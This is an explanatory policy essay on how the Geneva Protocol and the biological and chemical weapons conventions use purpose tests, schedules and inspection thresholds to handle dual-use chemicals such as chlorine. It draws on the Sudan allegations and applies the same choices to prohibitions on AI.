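# Purpose tests and annexed lists: what the chemical and biological weapons treaties offer as models for AI prohibitions

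## Why weapons treaties had to choose between lists and purposes

Chlorine is one of the most widely used industrial chemicals. Waterworks add small amounts to drinking water to kill germs. At high concentrations it damages the lungs and can kill. On 22 April 1915, the German army released about 160 tonnes of it against Allied lines near the Belgian town of Ypres. Modern chemical warfare began with that attack, according to *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990*, a brief from the European Union Institute for Security Studies.

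The latest allegations about chlorine come from Sudan, where the army has been fighting the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces since April 2023. The broadcaster France 24 investigated chlorine that an Indian company exported to Sudan (summarised in Kimball, *Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon*, 2026). The company said the Sudanese importer had promised to use it "only to treat potable water", a believable promise in a country where some 17 million people lack safe drinking water. France 24 found strong evidence that army aircraft dropped barrels of chlorine near an oil refinery north of Khartoum in September 2024. The Sudanese authorities deny using chemical weapons. A team that included former officials of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) interviewed eight witnesses and found their accounts credible, but could not reach a firm conclusion because of gaps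 in the evidence. The OPCW was still examining the allegations at the end of November 2026, according to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026).

Drafters of a chemical weapons ban have to decide how to treat substances like chlorine. Outlawing chlorine would deprive people of clean water. Stricter checks on deliveries alone could interrupt the supply in Sudan, according to allAfrica's *Le chlore, d'agent de potabilisation à arme chimique* (2026). But if the treaty ignored chlorine, any army would be free to drop it from aircraft. Arms control specialists call such substances dual-use, meaning that they are useful both for peaceful purposes and for weapons or other serious harm.

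Drafters of a weapons treaty can write the ban as a list, which names each forbidden thing, or as a purpose test, which forbids a thing according to what someone holds it or uses it for. A list misses anything not on it, including poisons that nobody has discovered yet. A purpose test depends on judging intentions, and a government that wants a weapon will usually have a peaceful explanation ready.

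### The export ban that failed in 1925

Diplomats ran into the problem at a naval conference in Washington in 1922, where a sub-committee on gas warfare concluded that states could not restrict the manufacture of any particular gas because the peacetime uses of several war gases were growing so fast. Most of its members also thought limiting the quantities was impractical, according to *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, an article on The Trench, a website about chemical and biological disarmament. The conference still agreed to a treaty article banning the use of gas in war, but the treaty never took effect because France objected to its submarine rules and refused to ratify it.

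The fuller debate came in Geneva in 1925, at a conference on the international arms trade convened by the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations. Jean Pascal Zanders reconstructs the debate from the conference records in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*. Theodore Burton, who led the American delegation, proposed that states prohibit the export of poisonous gases "intended or designed for use in connection with operations of war". He recognized that somebody would have to draw the line between gases for war and gases for industry, and suggested that the conference's military committee try. The French delegate Joseph Paul-Boncour asked that committee to define, if it could, which chemicals had no use in war and which served both war and peace.

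The committee could not separate war chemicals from peaceful ones. Its rapporteur (the member who reports on its behalf), the Italian general Alberto de Marinis, explained why in a speech that Arms Control Law's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015) reproduces at length. Scientists had advised that all the materials of chemical warfare were "in everyday use in peace industries". André Mayer, a professor at the Collège de France, saw very little difference between manufacturing medicines and war poisons. Enrique Zanetti, a chemist at Columbia University, warned that a country could convert its chemical factories to war production almost overnight. The line between the two kinds of chemical also moved over time, since some products that armies had first ordered purely as weapons were now used in farming.

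Another objection was that an export ban would be unfair. A country with a chemical industry could make its own gas, so the ban would disarm only countries without such an industry. Burton conceded this when he introduced the proposal, and Brazil and Turkey pressed the point.

A further difficulty, and the one that matters most for the later treaties, was legal. Burton's text already specified a purpose, since it covered only gases meant for war, but international law did not yet clearly forbid the use of gas in war. The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to possess it, the Washington treaty was not in force, and the lawyers at Geneva could not agree whether any general prohibition existed. The words "for use in connection with operations of war" therefore described what many governments believed they were still entitled to do. Colonel Lowe, of the British delegation, remarked that forbidding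 the export of gas "would not prevent its use". Zanders (2015), in *A Century of Chemical Weapons*, draws the general lesson that a purpose test works only once states have banned the use itself.

The delegates therefore dropped the export ban and turned to banning use instead. On 5 June the Swiss delegate urged the conference to declare gas warfare illegal immediately, and Burton proposed basing the text on the wording of the unratified Washington article. Three days later the Polish general Kazimierz Sosnkowski persuaded the delegates to restore a reference to bacteriological warfare that the drafters had left out. They signed the resulting agreement on 17 June 1925.

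The Geneva Protocol is barely a page long. It prohibits the use in war of poisonous gases, similar liquids and materials, and bacteriological methods of warfare, but it does not prohibit making or storing them. The ban bound states only towards other parties, and many reserved the right to reply in kind if an enemy used gas first. The Protocol took effect in 1928, and The Trench counted 147 states party to it in June 2025.

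### The 1932 definition

In February 1932 the League opened a much larger disarmament conference, also in Geneva. In May it gave the question of gas and germs to a Special Committee of fourteen states. The League of Nations' *Report to the General Commission* (1932) contains the committee's answer, which was the first to define a chemical weapon by its purpose.

The committee defined substances by their effects rather than listing them by chemical composition, because it wanted the definition to also cover poisons "which might be discovered subsequently". The definition included any substance that could harm a human being or an animal, however mildly. The committee set no minimum because, if some weak gases were lawful, soldiers under attack would find it hard to tell which gas they had met, and one side might accuse the other wrongly but in good faith.

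Taken alone, this definition would have covered many of the products in a pharmacy. So the committee added purpose, resolving that chemicals were weapons "only in virtue of the use that is made of them" and that the prohibition should apply to their use "for the purpose of injuring an adversary". Under its report, poisoning a well from which the enemy might drink counts as chemical warfare, even when no battle is going on. Disinfectants, medicines and pest control for an army's own troops do not count, and neither do the fumes from ordinary explosives, unless somebody has designed the explosive to give off more of them. On this reasoning, a waterworks may lawfully hold the same chlorine that would be a weapon in a barrel under an aircraft.

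Writers on the later treaties call this approach the "general purpose criterion". According to Zanders, the May report laid its foundations, and the first complete version appeared in the draft treaty before the same conference.

The May definition dealt with use in war, which the Soviet delegation complained was secondary to stopping states from preparing for chemical warfare in peacetime. The committee took up the question of peacetime preparation in the autumn and answered it in December, in the League of Nations' *Reply to the Questionnaire Submitted by the Bureau to the Special Committee* (1932). It was pessimistic about both lists and purpose tests.

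The committee accepted that a few substances, such as mustard gas, had no known use except in war. But any list of them would very soon need amending, because chemists doing ordinary research would discover new poisons and somebody might find a peaceful use for a poison already on the list. Even a perfect list would not delay a determined state for long, because a manufacturer could quickly make mustard gas from thiodiglycol, or from sulphur chloride and ethylene, all of which were easy to buy.

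The committee asked how anyone could discover a government's true purpose for its chemical industry. A farming country might subsidise fertiliser and gain the capacity to make explosives. A country fighting tropical disease might produce arsenic compounds and gain the capacity to make poison. Large stocks might be suspicious, but manufacturers also keep them because dyers change colours with the fashion and farmers need insecticide when the insects arrive. The members could think of only one reasonably clear case, in which a government orders, for its own account, a substance with no known use except in war. They judged that a ban on preparations would have little practical effect, apart from its moral value.

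That verdict rested partly on the committee's rejection of foreign inspections of chemical factories. The committee thought inspectors would have to watch nearly the whole industry and would expose trade secrets, and that a state could still hide the real capacity of its plants by storing spare parts. Sixty years later states did agree to international inspection, so the 1932 verdict does not simply carry over to the present, but intent is still difficult to prove.

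Britain proposed a draft treaty on 16 March 1933 that used both methods. One clause prohibited making, trading or possessing substances "exclusively suited" to chemical warfare, except in the quantities needed for protective experiments, medical research and laboratory work. Another prohibited the same activities for substances with both peaceful and military uses, but only where the holder intended to break the ban. The conference ended in 1934 without adopting a treaty, and states did not return to the subject in earnest until the late 1960s.

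### The two conventions and the OPCW

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It was the first treaty to outlaw a whole class of weapon of mass destruction. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. It uses a purpose test instead of a list of forbidden agents, and it has no inspectorate.

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature on 13 January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. It prohibits the use of chemical weapons as well as their development, production and stockpiling, and it obliges states to destroy those they have. It too defines the weapon by purpose. Its drafters also annexed three lists of chemicals, the Schedules, which tell inspectors where to look. Chlorine is on none of them, as OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* notes, but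 that does not make a chlorine bomb lawful. Any chemical that somebody intends as a weapon counts as one, listed or not, in the summary that WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) gives to students. (WFUNA is the World Federation of United Nations Associations.)

Both conventions require each state "never under any circumstances" to do what they prohibit, so a state may not retaliate in kind, a right many parties to the Geneva Protocol once reserved.

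The OPCW, in The Hague, carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. Member states declare their relevant chemicals and factories to it, and its inspectors check the declarations. The inspectors also monitored the destruction of members' declared stockpiles, which ended in July 2023 when the United States destroyed the last of its own. All member states meet in a Conference of the States Parties, which elects a smaller Executive Council. Sudan sits on the council, which is examining the allegations against Sudan's army, but will lose its seat when the next term begins in May 2027.

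### The same choice for artificial intelligence

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. One model may draft letters, write software and answer questions about chemistry. (The term is unrelated to the "general purpose criterion".) Much of what such a model can do is dual-use. For example, a model that can find security flaws in software helps both firms that want to repair them and thieves who want to break in.

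An AI red line is a use, capability or behaviour of AI that states agree, or are asked to agree, never to allow. Campaigners have been pressing governments to adopt red lines since 2025. Anyone drafting one faces the same choice as the delegates in Geneva. A list might name particular capabilities, such as giving working instructions for a nerve agent, or behaviours, such as a model copying itself to computers its operators do not control. It would be fairly easy to check, but like the list of poisons the committee rejected in 1932, it would soon need additions as new capabilities appeared and removals as old ones turned out to have ordinary uses. A purpose test might forbid anyone to build or use AI to attack a power grid. It would cover methods nobody has thought of yet, but someone would have to establish what the people involved intended.

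Purpose is harder to judge when many people are involved. The chlorine that went to Sudan passed from an exporter to an importer and then, if the allegations are right, to an air force, so at most some of them had the stated purpose. An AI model passes from the developer who trains it to deployers, who offer it in a product or service, and then to users, who give it tasks. Millions of people may use the same model on the same day. Inspectors can at least ask whether a waterworks needs as much chlorine as it has bought, but a similar check would not work for a model, because one copy can serve both honest users and thieves. And when a model copies itself to another computer without being asked, there may be no human purpose to judge.

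The failure of 1925 is also relevant to AI. Burton's export ban had no agreed prohibition on use to support it. Some uses of AI are already prohibited, since a person who uses a model to make a chemical weapon is still making a chemical weapon. But governments disagree about whether other purposes, such as mass surveillance, are wrong at all, so a purpose test for those would have to wait for, or bring about, an agreement on what to forbid.

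## The purpose test in the two conventions, clause by clause

The purpose tests in the two conventions had the support of the Geneva Protocol, which had by then outlawed the use of gas and germs in war. Burton's export clause had no such support in 1925. Each convention builds the test into its definition of the weapon. Both definitions are only a few lines long, but they differ in what a state has to explain about its stocks.

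### Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention

Under Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, states promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. The article names two peaceful purposes, "prophylactic" (preventing disease, for example with vaccines) and "protective" (defending people against an attack, for example with masks and detectors), and allows others. It also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in ...".

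The article does not mention use. The Harvard Sussex Program, a research group on chemical and biological weapons, drafted a treaty that would make work on such weapons an international crime. Its *Commentary to the Draft Convention* explains that use is still unlawful, because nobody can use a weapon without first acquiring or keeping it, and because Article VIII preserves every obligation under the Geneva Protocol.

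The prohibition also omits research. Nicholas Sims of the London School of Economics, whom the commentary quotes, saw this as a familiar pattern in arms control, where negotiators ban development but not research because of the limits of verification. He conceded that separating the two takes "a suspension of disbelief". Walter Krutzsch and Ralf Trapp, writing about the chemical treaty's ban on development, suggested that a laboratory's equipment and methods may show whether its work is research or development.

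The phrase "microbial or other biological agents" is open-ended. In *The INTENT Framework*, Bijl, Cürük and Ding (2025) treat this as the definition's great strength. They see no need to rewrite it for gene editing or for germs designed with AI, because a weapon made with these methods would still rely on a biological agent. But open wording can leave a ban's scope unclear. After Cuba accused the United States in 1996 of spreading a crop pest from aircraft, Denmark and the Netherlands stated that the convention does not cover insects.

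Toxins are poisons that living things produce, such as snake venom or the toxin of diphtheria. Britain agreed to name them in its draft of the treaty in July 1970, when it accepted an American amendment, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Germ Warfare Britain Accepts U.S. Amendment*. The final text covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so it also covers those that a chemist synthesises. An earlier draft in the American diplomatic record, *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume E-2*, lacks that phrase and the word "protective". Because the treaty includes "protective", a state can hold dangerous germs to develop defences against them without arguing that defence is a "peaceful" purpose.

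"Types" and "quantities" are separate requirements, and a holding has to satisfy both. A company that makes an anthrax vaccine can justify keeping anthrax bacteria, but it would struggle to explain a freezer full of plague. It would also struggle to explain far more anthrax than its vaccine production could consume. The treaty gives no figures for either requirement and has no article of definitions. States have filled in some of the meaning at their review conferences, which have added a series of agreed understandings, as UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* explains. (UNODA is the United Nations disarmament office.)

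The words "no justification" don't specify how good a justification has to be, which leaves room for abuse. The problem is serious for types, because almost any dangerous germ could infect a country's people and so gives that country some reason to study it. It is less serious for quantities, because a good reason to keep a small sample doesn't justify a large stock. Even so, a state can offer a weak justification for a large stock with little risk when no inspector will check whether it fits the amount held.

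The clause on equipment, by contrast, does not mention types, quantities or justification, and its scope depends on the word "designed". Negotiators tried to make that word more precise in the 1990s, while working on a protocol to add inspections to the treaty. The working texts of the BWC Ad Hoc Group, which ran the talks, put unagreed proposals in square brackets. One proposal would have replaced "designed to use" with "loaded with", and another referred to "special design features". A further BWC Ad Hoc Group text put "specifically" in brackets before "designed". An inspector can see whether a sprayer has germs in its tank, but "loaded with" would have excluded an empty bomb built only for germs. The talks collapsed in 2001, so the treaty still uses "designed" without further qualification.

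### Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, as published by the OPCW, defines chemical weapons as toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients used to make them), munitions "specifically designed" to cause harm by releasing them, and equipment "specifically designed" for use directly with such munitions. Each counts on its own, so an empty nerve-gas shell is a chemical weapon, as is nerve gas in a storage tank.

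A toxic chemical is any chemical that "can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm" to people or animals through its "chemical action on life processes". The requirement of chemical action excludes ordinary explosives, which kill by blast. *Fundamental Provisions*, published by India's national authority for the convention (NACWC), points out that weedkillers are also excluded because the definition covers only harm to people and animals, although the preamble recognises that other agreements prohibit herbicides as a method of warfare. But the word "can" sets no minimum dose. Read literally, the definition includes bleach, nicotine and most medicines, since all can poison people in large enough amounts. The convention's coverage is wider still because it includes precursors, meaning any reactant that takes part "at any stage" in making a toxic chemical.

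The Chemical Weapons Convention's definition first counts much of the chemical industry's output as weapons, then exempts nearly all of it. Toxic chemicals and precursors are weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the exception holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* states that the treaty's "default condition is prohibition".

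Article II lists four permitted purposes:

- **Peaceful work.** The treaty mentions industry, agriculture, research, medicine and pharmaceuticals, and adds "other peaceful purposes".
- **Protection.** The work must be "directly related" to protection against toxic chemicals or chemical weapons. Training soldiers to trust their gas masks would qualify.
- **Military uses that do not rely on poisoning.** Armies may keep toxic fuels, lubricants and cleaning fluids.
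- **Law enforcement.** This includes riot control at home, and states disagree about how much else it allows.

The examples about armies come from the United States government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, which also gives an example of a wrong "type". Catching escaped prisoners is law enforcement, a permitted purpose, but police could not lawfully use nerve gas to do it. Nerve gas kills, so it is the wrong type of chemical for that purpose, even if the police are sincere.

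NACWC describes the exception as combining a subjective element, the holder's intent, with an objective one, the types and quantities of chemicals. The objective element protects against abuse of the intent element, because a government can easily make up a peaceful intention but would find it much harder to fake a fertiliser plant that consumes 500 tonnes of a chemical each year.

The rules on hardware are narrower. The American *Article-by-Article Analysis* takes "directly" in the clause on equipment to mean "solely". Artillery and aircraft that could deliver gas therefore fall outside the definition, because they can also deliver other things. If the clause covered everything capable of delivering gas, states would have had to destroy much of their ordinary military equipment.

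### Perry Robinson's reading

The best-known account of what the chemical definition does comes from Julian Perry Robinson, a British scholar trained in chemistry and law who studied these weapons from the 1960s onwards and helped to direct the Harvard Sussex Program. In *Memorandum submitted by Professor J P Perry Robinson, University of Sussex*, his evidence to a House of Commons committee in 2000, he wrote that the purpose test means the convention "is not in fact a prohibition of chemical weapons at all". It prohibits particular purposes to which people may put chemicals.

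He thought the negotiators had two main reasons for this design. Many chemicals have both military and peaceful uses, so banning the chemicals would have harmed activities on which society depends. And a treaty that only listed substances would have tied the controls to the technology of its time and missed weapons developed later. He added that the negotiators copied the design from the biological treaty. The Special Committee of 1932 had reasoned in much the same way.

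States have since endorsed the second reason. Before the first review conference of the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2003, the OPCW's scientific advisers warned that the number of unlisted chemicals that could do considerable harm had grown. They said that without the broad definition, the convention would not cover novel agents, including "undisclosed or undiscovered" ones. The conference agreed that the definitions still covered new scientific developments, as Graham Pearson recounts in *The Importance of Implementation of the General Purpose Criterion* (2006).

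Perry Robinson's formula fits chemicals better than hardware, because the convention bans substances with both peaceful and weapons uses only when they are meant for a prohibited purpose, but bans some objects outright where it is hard to think of an innocent use. A shell designed to spread nerve gas is a chemical weapon even if its present owner wants it only as a museum piece, since the clause on munitions has no exception for permitted purposes. The convention also outlaws plants that have produced certain listed chemicals, or any other potential weapon chemical for which the country has no lawful use above one tonne a year.

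### Who has to explain

The biological convention's test is whether anyone can justify a holding. The chemical convention's test starts with what the holder intended, then checks that claim against the types and quantities held. On their plain wording, the two tests give the same answer in most cases.

| What the holder intends | Type and quantity | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
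|---|---|---|---|
| A peaceful use | Fit that use | Lawful | Lawful |
| A peaceful use | Do not fit it | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| A hostile use | Would fit a peaceful use | Prohibited on the usual reading, but the words leave room for argument | Prohibited |
| A hostile use | Would not fit any peaceful use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The hard case is a government that holds a small stock with hostile intent. The chemical convention prohibits the stock, because its exception never applies to someone who intends harm. Under the biological convention's wording, the government could argue that its few vials are allowed because any hospital laboratory could justify the same type and quantity, whatever the government's own plans. Most writers would reject this argument because, in their view, the justification must be the holder's real purpose. Meselson and Robinson (2004), in *A Draft Convention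 to Prohibit Biological and Chemical Weapons*, treat both treaties as banning "activities undertaken with hostile intent". The negotiators surely wanted this, but reading it into the biological convention takes a step of interpretation that the chemical convention does not need.

The two wordings also differ in who has to explain. Read literally, the biological treaty requires an accuser to rule out every peaceful justification, including ones the holder has not yet thought of, to show a breach. Under the chemical treaty, a chemical counts as a weapon until someone shows that it falls within the exception, so the holder has to name a permitted purpose and show that the amounts match it. Neither text sets a formal burden of proof, and in a real dispute both sides would bring whatever evidence they had.

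The surrounding articles widen the difference. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state must make sure that toxic chemicals on its territory serve only permitted purposes. It must also make every effort to clear up doubts about its compliance, and another member can demand an inspection of any site, NACWC explains. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a member that suspects a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, but it cannot send inspectors. A government accused under that treaty may therefore offer a weak justification, or none, and its accusers will have few means of checking its purposes.

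States can accept a presumption against themselves in a treaty, but it does not carry over easily to individuals in criminal trials, where a court cannot presume a chemist guilty until she proves that her solvents are for paint. Under the Harvard Sussex draft, a person would commit an offence only by acting "knowingly", and could plead a reasonable belief that the conduct was lawful. The *Commentary to the Draft Convention* defends this as protection for subordinates who did not understand what they were working on.

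Bijl and colleagues call intent "practically impossible to prove" and propose that assessors of biological laboratories look instead at four observable factors: technical risk, oversight by managers, negligence and transparency. Assessors would look for justified storage quantities, among other things. They would score each factor from one to four, and the average would place the laboratory in a tier. Placement in the top tier could be grounds for a formal investigation, but would not in itself amount to an accusation that the state is making weapons.

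The scheme turns the vague word "justification" into questions that a laboratory can answer with documents, but it measures carefulness as much as purpose. A badly run university laboratory with missing paperwork could score worse than a weapons programme with trained staff, good containment and a plausible cover story, unless the programme's secrecy revealed its purpose. The three acknowledge that combining safety with security can make it harder to distinguish accidents from deliberate violations.

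### Chlorine at a waterworks and in a barrel

Suppose a waterworks serves a town of 100,000 people who each use 200 litres a day, and adds two milligrams of chlorine to each litre. It would need 40 kilograms of chlorine a day, or roughly 15 tonnes a year. A one-tonne drum would last 25 days, and a reserve of four drums would last a little over three months.

Chlorine is a toxic chemical under Article II because it can kill, but the four drums are not weapons. The works intends them for a peaceful purpose, chlorine is the right type of chemical for disinfecting water, and the quantity matches the number of customers. If a drum accidentally leaks and kills two workers, the chlorine is still not a weapon, because nobody's purpose has changed.

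Now suppose the same works orders 150 tonnes, which is ten years' supply. The manager's good intentions are no longer enough. She may have an explanation, for example that the works has become the depot for a whole province, and an inspector could check it by counting the other towns and their customers. Without such an explanation, the quantity does not fit the purpose, and the exception in the Chemical Weapons Convention does not apply.

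Finally, suppose the army takes one drum and fills ten barrels with 100 kilograms of chlorine each, to drop on a rebel town. Legally, the chlorine becomes a weapon as soon as the army intends it for the attack, even before anyone opens the drum. A barrel rebuilt specifically to release the gas on impact also becomes a weapon, but the aircraft does not, because it can carry many other loads.

The quantity check would probably miss this case. The works' annual consumption would appear to rise from 15 tonnes to 16, which a hot summer or a dirtier river could explain. Industry worldwide produces and uses more than 55 million tonnes of chlorine a year, according to The Trench, which concludes that these volumes make any inspection scheme impossible. It adds that none of the negotiators in the late 1980s and early 1990s expected chlorine to return as a weapon of choice.

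Pearson gave a reason why such attacks leave so little trace. States that wanted chemical weapons for retaliation needed agents that would keep for years, so they built stockpiles. Iraq under Saddam Hussein sought chemical weapons to use at a time of its own choosing, and an attacker of that kind can use whatever toxic chemical is available, so it holds no stockpile for an inspector to find. The types-and-quantities test is good at exposing large military programmes of the older sort, but much less good at exposing an improvised attack with a common chemical.

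### A gram and a tonne of toxin

The test works better for a laboratory's toxin, because the lawful uses require only small amounts. Toxins fall under both conventions, since they are both biological products and toxic chemicals. Suppose a laboratory developing an antidote to a toxin runs 5,000 tests a year and uses a tenth of a milligram in each, or half a gram a year. It can easily justify a stock of one gram, which is two years' supply, under either treaty, but a stock of one tonne would last two million years.

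The tonne of toxin fails the biological test because no antidote programme could justify that much, and it fails the chemical test because the quantity does not fit the claimed purpose. Both failures are clear without knowing the director's intentions. Even if the director sincerely believed that more toxin means better science, the tonne would still be a weapon under the plain words of both treaties.

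Fifty grams would be much harder to judge. That is a century's supply, but the laboratory might say that it ordered a single large batch so that every experiment would use identical material. This is reasonable scientific practice up to a point, but neither treaty gives a quantity at which the explanation stops being good enough. The Harvard Sussex draft deliberately sets no minimum quantity, because a threshold would offer a "safe harbor" to anyone who kept production just below it. Without a threshold, somebody has to judge each case.

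The type of chemical matters even when the quantity is small. A laboratory that studies wheat diseases, and does no work on the toxin or on protection against it, may have no justification for holding even one gram. The same gram would also be a chemical weapon if an official held it to poison a rival, although that amount would be ordinary for an antidote laboratory.

A small stock is weaker evidence of peaceful intentions for living agents than for chemicals, because bacteria multiply. Making a tonne of toxin requires equipment, raw materials and time, whereas a laboratory with one vial of bacteria and a suitable fermenter can grow a large amount when it wants to. An inspector would therefore learn more from the size of the fermenters and the reasons for having them than from the size of the stock.

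### Purpose, design, effect and capability

The definitions in the two conventions rely on what a thing can do and what its makers designed it to do, as well as on its purpose, though the conventions are usually described as purpose-based. Other treaties use a fourth test, based on effects. Drafters of a ban can use these tests separately or together, and it helps to know what evidence each one requires.

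Purpose is what a person means to do with a thing. It can change while the thing stays the same, as with the chlorine in the stolen drum, and investigators usually have to infer it from plans, orders, quantities and concealment.

Design refers to what the maker built the object to do. NACWC treats it as a form of intent, since a munition is a chemical weapon because of its maker's aim. But that aim leaves physical evidence, such as a filling port or a burster charge of an unusual size, which remains after the shell changes hands. A design test therefore requires less guesswork about the present owner's intentions. It works poorly against improvised weapons, because an attacker can do a great deal of harm with things that others designed for ordinary use.

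An effects test depends on what happens. The Environmental Modification Convention of 1977 prohibits hostile changes to the natural environment that cause serious harm to another party. In 1992 its members confirmed, in a declaration quoted in the American *Article-by-Article Analysis*, that this includes using herbicides in war if they upset a region's ecological balance and so cause "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects". Investigators can measure damage to a forest without establishing what a commander intended. But they can do so only after the damage is done, so a ban that depended wholly on effects would not cover a stockpile.

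Capability concerns what a thing could do, regardless of anyone's intent. The chemical treaty's definition of a toxic chemical is a capability test, since a chemical qualifies if it "can" cause harm. Laboratories can measure toxicity in advance, which makes capability the easiest of the four to check before an attack. A ban based on capability alone would outlaw chlorine, most medicines and every army's artillery. The treaty therefore uses capability only to identify substances that need a justification, then applies purpose, type and quantity to decide which are weapons.

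The same distinctions apply to AI. A rule against using a model to attack a power grid is a purpose test. A rule against training a model specifically for such attacks is a design test. A rule that applies only after a blackout is an effect test, and a rule against any model that could carry out the attack is a capability test. The design test is likely to miss many of a general-purpose model's dangerous capabilities, because a developer may train a model to write and repair software, find afterwards that it can also break into control systems, and truthfully deny having designed it for that. A capability test would cover the model, but would do so even when the grid's own engineers were using it to find weaknesses before attackers did.

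## What the chemical schedules do and do not do

The Chemical Weapons Convention names chemicals in an annex rather than in Article II. The annex sorts 47 entries, some of them single chemicals and others families of related ones, into three schedules. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". They identify chemicals for "the application of verification measures", which means declarations and inspections. The OPCW therefore monitors listed chemicals far more closely than chlorine, which is unlisted, though the ban covers both.

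### How states sort the chemicals

Under the annex's guidelines for each schedule, states weigh a chemical's danger against its peaceful uses. They must consider these criteria, but a chemical does not have to meet all of them.

Schedule 1 is for chemicals that states have developed, stockpiled or used as weapons and that have "little or no use" for permitted purposes. Its guidelines also cover close chemical relatives of listed chemicals and ingredients one production stage away from them. Sarin, a nerve agent, and ricin, a poison from castor beans, are both on Schedule 1.

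Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. One of them is thiodiglycol, which is used to make water-based inks, dyes, plastics and mustard gas. The Special Committee of 1932 used it as an example of how easily a manufacturer could buy the materials for a weapon.

Schedule 3 covers chemicals that may be produced in large commercial quantities. Phosgene, a choking gas, is listed because armies have used it as a weapon, though factories now use it to make foams, coatings and medicines. The schedule also includes triethanolamine, which is found in personal care products and can be used to make a type of mustard agent, according to the OPCW's *Scheduled chemicals and riot control agents* (2024).

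On these guidelines, chlorine looks like a candidate for Schedule 3. The likeliest reason for its absence is the sheer volume of the trade.

Listing families of chemicals saves negotiators from naming every variant. The entry that includes sarin covers every molecule with the same core and any combination of certain side groups. It can still be unclear whether an entry covers a particular chemical, and the OPCW's scientific advisers have warned against relying only on registry numbers, the catalogue codes chemists use to identify substances, to decide. Britain goes by molecular structure instead. Under the government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance*, a laboratory needs a licence for most salts of Schedule 1 chemicals, and for versions that differ only in the spatial arrangement of their atoms or in their isotopes.

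### What a listing triggers

Schedule 1 has the strictest rules, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. A state may make or hold these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and may never have more than one tonne of them in total. It must normally produce them at a single small facility, where no reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres. Other approved facilities may make up to 10 kilograms a year each.

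These rules go further than Article II. A company could not sell a Schedule 1 chemical as a pesticide, however well it worked, even though agriculture is a permitted purpose in the main treaty. The one-tonne ceiling also settles some disputes about quantity. A state with two tonnes of sarin is in breach, so nobody has to judge whether that is a reasonable amount for antidote research.

The fixed numbers are much less useful for small amounts. A laboratory that synthesises less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine does not have to declare the work to the OPCW. The antidote laboratory with fifty grams of toxin could therefore fall below the threshold even if its toxin were on the schedule, and its own government would then have to decide whether fifty grams was too much.

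For the other categories, a plant's annual quantities determine whether the state must declare it and whether the OPCW may routinely inspect it.

| Category | Example | Declaration above | Inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, specially marked toxic chemical | BZ, which causes delirium | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | Amiton, a nerve agent | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, precursors | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
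| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Many pesticides | 30 tonnes of one chemical | 200 tonnes of one chemical |
| All unlisted organic chemicals together | Many industrial products | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

The Schedule 2 figures apply to plants that produce, process or consume the chemical, while those for Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals apply only to production. States must also report national totals for Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals, so British companies have to tell their government about any amount of these chemicals they make or trade.

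Inspections at Schedule 2 plants come closest to a routine check of what a chemical is used for. The operator has to state its purpose, including the type of product it went into and any buyers abroad. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, inspectors then look for undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, production figures that do not match the declaration, and diversion of the chemical to weapons. They may see the relevant records and have up to 96 hours for the inspection.

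Plants that make unlisted organic chemicals get a lighter check. The OPCW visits them because of their "versatile production capabilities", according to Britain's *OPCW Inspection Guidance* (2016). A plant that makes a phosphorus-based pesticide, for example, has some of the equipment and skills needed to make a nerve agent. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities* describes the rules. The OPCW picks sites at random, weighted by geography and by what it knows of each plant, and gives at least 120 hours' notice. A visit lasts no more than 24 hours unless the state agrees to extend it. The inspectors check the declaration and, in particular, that the plant is not producing any Schedule 1 chemical, so even at these plants they are mainly looking for listed chemicals.

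In any one year, a state's Schedule 3 plants and unlisted-chemical plants can together receive no more than three inspections plus 5% of the number of declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 such sites would have at most eight visits a year. One with 1,000 would have at most 20, or one visit per site every fifty years on average. Plants that make chlorine are exempt from these inspections unless they also make a chemical that is covered, because the unlisted category includes only organic chemicals and chlorine is not one.

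### Two definitions that depend on the lists

The convention does use the schedules in two definitions, including that of a riot control agent, such as tear gas. Article II defines this as any chemical "not listed in a Schedule" that quickly causes irritation or disabling effects which disappear soon after exposure ends. States may use these agents for domestic riot control but not as a method of warfare, and must declare which ones they hold for riot control.

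A chemical must be absent from the schedules to count as a riot control agent, but that is not enough. Chlorine is unlisted and irritates the eyes and lungs, but it can also do permanent damage, so it does not qualify. The OPCW's scientific advisers reviewed 60 candidate chemicals and found 17 that fitted the definition, including CS gas and several relatives of the substance that makes chillies hot. If states added one of the 17 to a schedule, it would no longer count as a riot control agent, whatever its effects.

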